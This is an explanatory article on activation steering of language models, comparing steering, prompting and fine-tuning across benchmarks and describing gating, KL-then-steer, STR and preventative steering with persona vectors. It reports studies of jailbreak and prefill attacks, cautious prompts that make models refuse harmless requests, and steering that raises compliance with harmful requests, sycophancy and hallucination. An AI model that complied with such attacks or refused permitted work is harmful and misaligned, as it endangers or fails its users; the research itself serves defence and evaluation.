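Suppose a developer tests two ways of steering a model towards friendliness. This invented table shows how many percentage points each one adds to a friendliness score and takes off MMLU accuracy.

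| Strength | Method A: friendliness | Method A: MMLU | Method B: friendliness | Method B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | −1 | +20 | −2 |
| 2 | +20 | −3 | +40 | −5 |
| 4 | +40 | −9 | +80 | −14 |

Method B lowers accuracy less than method A for both a 20-point and a 40-point rise in friendliness. A 20-point rise requires a strength of 2 with A, which lowers accuracy by 3 points, but only a strength of 1 with B, which lowers it by 2. For a 40-point rise, A lowers accuracy by 9 points and B by 5. Comparing the methods only at a strength of 2 would have led the developer to choose A, because B lowers accuracy by 5 points at that strength.

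Dividing the accuracy loss by the friendliness gain doesn't solve the problem, because the ratio rises with strength for both methods, which gives an advantage to whichever one the developer tested at a lower strength. Method A at a strength of 1 loses 0.10 points of accuracy per point of friendliness, and method B at a strength of 2 loses 0.125, so A again looks better.

When one setting changes the target behavior more than another and also does less harm, it is the better choice, and the two can be compared without matching their effects. If neither setting is better on both measures, the methods' curves of harm against effect may cross, and the developer has to decide how large an effect the product needs before choosing a method.

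In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) test each method at a single strength, because a company is unlikely to retune a steered model for every new kind of prompt. They pick the strength that best controls the target behavior on separate calibration questions, then keep it for all other tests. On a hallucination test with Llama-2-7B-Chat, contrastive activation addition raised accuracy from 0.58 to 0.84, while a vector built by principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations vary most, lowered it to 0.28. The principal component method also tended to do more damage to the Llama models' general abilities.

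Their design suits a decision about one finished product better than a choice between two methods that both work, because picking the strength that gives the most control ignores side effects. A slightly weaker setting might keep nearly all of the effect and do much less harm.

### SteerScope

An earlier benchmark had already found prompting hard to beat. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tried to make two Gemma-2 models work 500 different concepts into their answers to ordinary instructions. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for its use of the concept (C), its relevance to the instruction (R) and its fluency (F). The overall score was

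3/(1/C + 1/R + 1/F)

or zero if any of the three was zero, so a fluent answer about the concept that ignored the user's question scored nothing. Prompting averaged 0.894, LoRA 0.615 and the best method that Wu and colleagues classed as steering 0.543. The simple difference between average activations, the basis of many steering experiments, scored 0.239.

This benchmark measured only two side effects, relevance and fluency. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues released SteerScope, which uses concepts from the same source and the same two models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, but has 15 measures. One is the concept score, and three cover how well each method works in other languages and how much it depends on its training examples. The other 11 measure side effects:

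- relevance to the instruction and fluency
- MMLU, MATH, SuperGLUE (language understanding) and IFEval
- TruthfulQA, which tests belief in common misconceptions
- the size of the two BBQ bias scores, for ambiguous and disambiguated questions
- how often the model complies with harmful requests and refuses harmless ones

To combine them, Yang and colleagues divide the loss on each measure by the measure's full range and take the average:

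composite = (1/11) × Σ (loss ÷ range)

A composite of 0.10 means the measures worsened by 10% of their range on average. Improvements count as negative losses, so a gain on one test can hide a loss on another.

They compared 23 methods, of which 19 change activations, two are prompts and two are forms of fine-tuning. Any activation steering method that had a larger effect on the target than their main prompt also had a larger composite side effect. The strongest steering method, A-PSR, learns to imitate the effect of a prompt by steering at every layer, with a strength that varies from token to token. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, out of a possible 2, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

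But prompting did not have the largest effect. The table shows results for the 9-billion-parameter model on English instructions and 50 concepts. All three scores range from 0 to 2, and each method was run at the strength that gave it the best overall score.

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
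| Blunt fixed prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Difference between averages | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Same, with shuffled labels | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The blunt prompt told the model to include the concept even if the answer made no sense. A-PSR had almost the same effect and lost less than half as much relevance, though it lost slightly more fluency. Learned steering may therefore be a better choice than a blunt prompt for a developer who needs a very strong effect. Steering with the difference between averages, a simpler method, lost nearly twice as much relevance as A-PSR and had a third of the effect, so results from simple vectors can understate how well steering can work.

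LoRA's result may reflect its training settings. Yang and colleagues trained the larger model with LoRA for 24 passes at a learning rate of 0.005, which is high even for LoRA. In experiments by Joshi and colleagues, gentler settings greatly reduced forgetting.

Weak steering sometimes improved scores on tests unrelated to the target. When Yang and colleagues reversed the vectors and repeated the MMLU test on the smaller model, the gains disappeared or became losses. If any slight disturbance could help, as Soo and colleagues had suggested, the reversed vectors should have helped too. The gains more likely came from a link between the added concept and the skills that MMLU tests.

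### How far the SteerScope result extends

The composite gives every measure equal weight, but a company building a mathematics tutor would care more about MATH scores than about whether answers mention a topic gracefully. Yang and colleagues tested a million random weightings. With all weightings equally likely, no other method beat the main prompt on both effect and harm in 99.8% of draws on the smaller model and 99.9% on the larger. When the weights fell mostly on a few measures, the figures dropped to 88.6% and 92.1%. A developer who cares about only one or two abilities may therefore find a method that is better than the prompt on both counts. The test is also fairly easy for prompting to pass, because a method with a much stronger effect but slightly more harm does not count as beating it.

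The two BBQ measures are noisy. Yang and colleagues used only 20 questions per concept, split between ambiguous and disambiguated ones, and took the absolute value of the resulting score. A model with no bias that gives ten answers other than "unknown" would have an average absolute score of about 0.25 by chance. Averaging over 500 concepts doesn't remove this error, because absolute values can't cancel out. Steering that only changes how often the model answers "unknown" could therefore change its measured bias.

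Two of the ability tests are also undemanding. MMLU scores came from the probabilities of the answer letters, with no written reasoning, and the MATH questions came only from the easiest level.

Side effects grew when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. On the smaller model, the HyperSteer method had almost the same effect on the target in these languages as in English, but its loss of relevance rose from 0.34 in English to 0.72 in the others. The main prompt's loss rose from 0.11 to 0.20. A developer who tests only in English could miss much of the harm to other users.

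Both Gemma-2 models are small and date from 2024, and newer models may respond differently. Wu and colleagues found that prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while their best steering method scored no higher on the larger model. Prompting's advantage may grow as models get better at following instructions, but two models from one family are weak evidence for a trend. The targets were also mostly topics to mention, which are easier to achieve with a prompt than resistance to attack.

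### What steering offers that prompts do not

A developer can adjust steering strength in small steps and for each request, without retraining the model. Rewording a prompt gives less predictable control. Steering can also affect behaviour that a prompt barely changes. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) found this in *Steering Without Side Effects* when they tried to make Llama-2-7B-Chat resist harmful requests.

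They used ordinary jailbreaks and a "prefill" attack, in which the attacker writes the start of a harmful answer and the model continues it. They measured general helpfulness with MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations scored out of 10.

| Version of the model | Jailbreaks that worked | Prefill attacks that worked | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Steered, strength 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
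| Steered, strength 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| First cautious prompt | 11.6% | 90% | 3.54 |
| Second cautious prompt | 15.2% | 88% | 4.44 |
| Preference training | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |

The prompts stopped more jailbreaks than steering did, but they made the model refuse many harmless requests. The prompts hardly affected the prefill attack, stopping only one or two more of its 50 requests, while the stronger steering stopped nine more. The prefilled opening of a harmful answer may outweigh an earlier instruction to be careful, whereas steering acts on every new token. Stickland and colleagues tried only two cautious prompts, so better wording might have worked.

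Preference training gave the best balance, perhaps because half of its data was general conversation. Stickland and colleagues conclude that steering is a useful addition to fine-tuning and not a replacement for it.

No method works best for every target. Sprejer and colleagues found that prompting for a style preserved exam scores better than Auto Steer did. However, Siddique and colleagues found that steering against bias outperformed a fairness prompt on both BBQ and MMLU.

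### Steering only when the input calls for it

If a steering vector does harm mainly on requests that don't need it, the simplest remedy is to switch it off for those requests. For example, if steering lowers a score by 8 points and a classifier switches it on for only 10% of harmless requests, the average loss on harmless requests falls to 0.8 points, although the affected users still get the full 8-point drop.

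Stickland and colleagues tried two classifiers: a small probe that read the activations in layer 20 of the model's 32, and Llama Guard 2, a separate safety model with 8 billion parameters. The probe wrongly flagged 20% of the MT-Bench questions. Llama Guard 2 flagged none, so steering no longer affected the MT-Bench score when it was used. On their set of attacks and risky requests, the probe flagged 67% and Llama Guard 2 flagged 70%. Some of the unflagged requests were not clearly harmful. Steering the model only on flagged requests made it slightly less resistant to attack but much more helpful.

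MT-Bench is an easy test for such a classifier because few of its questions look dangerous. Mistakes are more likely on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as the question about a prop knife, so a developer should test the classifier on those too.

The decision can also vary within a single request. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026), a gate at each steered layer sets the strength for every token:

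1. The researchers collect texts with the unwanted behaviour, such as toxic language, and neutral texts that steering should leave alone.
2. They average the model's activations over each text.
3. At each layer, they train a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of average apart.
4. While the model runs, the classifier reads each token's activation and gives a probability g that it belongs with the unwanted texts.
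5. The layer blends the original activation h with its steered version T(h):

h' = (1 − g)h + gT(h)

If steering adds αv, the gated result is h + gαv, so the gate multiplies the steering strength by g. With α = 4, a neutral token with g = 0.05 gets a strength of 0.2, while a toxic one with g = 0.9 gets 3.6.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that adding their gate to existing steering methods results in less toxicity, for the same loss of general performance, than using those methods alone. The gate also did better than three earlier forms of conditional steering. One of these, CAST, either steers or does not, so it cannot steer weakly in doubtful cases.

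A gate works only if the model's activations distinguish the two kinds of text. In a layer where they don't, g stays near 0.5 and every token gets half-strength steering, so the researchers suggest skipping such layers. Conditional steering worked poorly for demographic bias in *SteeringSafety*, where biased questions were too similar to ordinary ones. It also helps less when the target behavior is wanted in every conversation, though a company that wants its agent to be friendly throughout could still switch the vector off while the agent writes tool calls.

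### Training a model to limit the side effects of steering

A model never encounters steering vectors in its normal training, which may be one reason why they disrupt it. Stickland and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to cope with them, using a method called KL-then-steer:

1. They build vectors from sentences about harmful concepts, such as crime, and harmless ones, such as tennis.
2. They add a randomly chosen vector, at a random strength in either direction, while the model reads ordinary questions.
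3. They train the model to keep its output probabilities close to those of the original, unsteered model. The penalty is the KL divergence between the two.
4. In some training batches they add no vector, so that the model also keeps its abilities when nobody steers it.
5. After training, they steer the model with a vector for the behaviour they want.

After this training, steering vectors still changed the model's response to jailbreaks, because the training used ordinary questions, which are very different from jailbreaks.

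At a steering strength of 0.75, the original and retrained models resisted prefill attacks and jailbreaks equally well, so their MT-Bench scores can be compared directly. The original scored 4.67, down from 6.53 without steering, and the retrained model scored 5.17, so retraining recovered about a quarter of the loss. At a strength of 0.5, the original scored 6.05 and the retrained model 6.43, so retraining recovered most of the smaller loss. At that strength, the original was slightly more resistant to prefill attacks but less resistant to jailbreaks.

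The retrained model also did better than the original when both were steered with a vector against sycophancy at the same strength. It chose the user's suggested answer less often and was right more often, so a developer may not have to repeat the training for each new vector.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, retrain only the part of the model that receives the steering vector. They replace one feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, with a much wider network in which few features are active at once. The training aims to strengthen steering's effect on the target behaviour, keep steering from changing the model's responses to harmful requests, and preserve the unsteered model's behaviour. They then freeze the replacement and build ordinary steering vectors inside it, using at most 256 of its 65,536 or more features.

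The target was corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction. Each cell in the table gives the probability of the corrigible answer, then the share of harmful requests the model complied with, in percent. The steering vectors come from contrastive activation addition and are always applied at a strength of 2.

| Model | Original, unsteered | Original, steered | With replacement, unsteered | With replacement, steered |
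|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 77.1, 11.4 | 80.3, 45.9 | 78.5, 10.9 | 79.5, 14.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7, 17.2 | 83.2, 25.8 | 79.3, 16.3 | 82.2, 14.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 73.2, 10.9 | 81.5, 32.8 | 78.2, 11.1 | 84.1, 12.3 |

Steering the original Gemma-3-4B towards accepting correction quadrupled its compliance with harmful requests, but the replacement prevented nearly all of that increase. The requests came from three datasets that the researchers had not used in training, so the protection extended beyond the training examples.

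Comparing the models at one fixed strength favours the method, though, because steering had less effect with the replacement in all three models. In Gemma-3-4B, it raised corrigibility by 3.2 points in the original and by only 1.0 in the model with the replacement. Some of the drop in harmful compliance may therefore come from the vector's weaker effect. The clearest evidence for the method is from Gemma-3-12B, where the steered model with the replacement was both more corrigible and less compliant with harmful requests than the steered original. About 5 of the 11 points it gained in corrigibility came from the replacement alone, before any steering.

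Yu, Liu and colleagues trained the replacement to protect responses to harmful requests and then measured those responses. A developer who also wants to protect mathematics or fairness would need to add training examples for each and test each separately.

### Steering during training

Steering can also prevent side effects of fine-tuning. The method uses persona vectors, which represent character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automated process takes a written description of a trait and generates some responses that show the trait and some that don't. It then derives the persona vector from the contrast between the two groups, as in contrastive activation addition.

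Subtracting this vector while the model runs can suppress a trait that fine-tuning has introduced. In preventative steering, developers instead add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already pushes the model towards the unwanted trait, the weights no longer have to change in that direction to fit the training data.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the training data call for an amount d of some trait, and the vector supplies an amount s. The weights then have to supply only the rest:

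trait after removing the vector ≈ d − s

If a model starts with 20 units of a trait and fitting the training data requires 80, ordinary training raises it to 80. If developers add a steering vector that supplies the other 60 during training, the model can fit the data without changing, and it still has 20 units when they remove the vector. Real traits don't add up this neatly, so developers have to find the right vector strength by experiment.

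*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, a post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tests the method on a model learning new facts. To a model, a true fact it has never seen resembles a made-up one, so training on new facts may teach it to state things it doesn't know. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each reworded as 20 short conversations. They measured its accuracy on new wordings of the questions, its tendency to hallucinate and its MMLU score.

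The model knew about 6% of the facts before training and 93% after plain fine-tuning, but it also hallucinated more. The researchers then compared steering during training with steering at inference, when the trained model answers questions, using the strength of each that brought hallucination back to its original level. Accuracy on the new facts was 79% with steering during training and 37% with steering at inference. Steering at inference also substantially lowered MMLU accuracy, while steering during training largely preserved it.

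The remaining 14-point loss is still a side effect. A vector that represents stating uncertain things probably overlaps with whatever the model uses to state a newly learned fact, so the two may be hard to separate completely.

Readers questioned the claim in the original announcement of persona vectors that preventative steering caused little or no loss of ability. One pointed out that, with training data that made a model "evil", steering at a strength of 1 reduced the evil score from about 90 to about 50 and MMLU accuracy from about 58% to about 50%. An 8-point loss of accuracy is not negligible, especially when about half of the unwanted behaviour remains.

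Another reader suspected that the method would do more harm on ordinary training data, and the researchers replied with a preliminary test. They trained a model on correct medical advice while adding the "evil" vector at a strength of 3. MMLU accuracy was 72.4% before training, 72.3% after training with the vector, and 68.8% after the same training without it. The rate of bad medical advice fell from 12% to 4% with or without the vector. The result is reassuring about ordinary data but leaves the loss the first reader pointed out unexplained. The 3.5-point advantage over plain training could also be variation between training runs.

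The follow-up post extends this test to more traits and to training data that the model had written itself. MMLU accuracy hardly changed, but sycophancy and hallucination fell from their normal levels to about zero. The simplified calculation predicts this drop. If fitting ordinary data requires 20 units of a trait and the vector supplies 60, the weights learn to counteract the vector, and the model ends up with less of the trait than it started with. However, a model can also hallucinate less by declining questions it could have answered correctly. MMLU would not detect this because it is multiple choice, so developers who use preventative steering should also test how often the model declines open questions.
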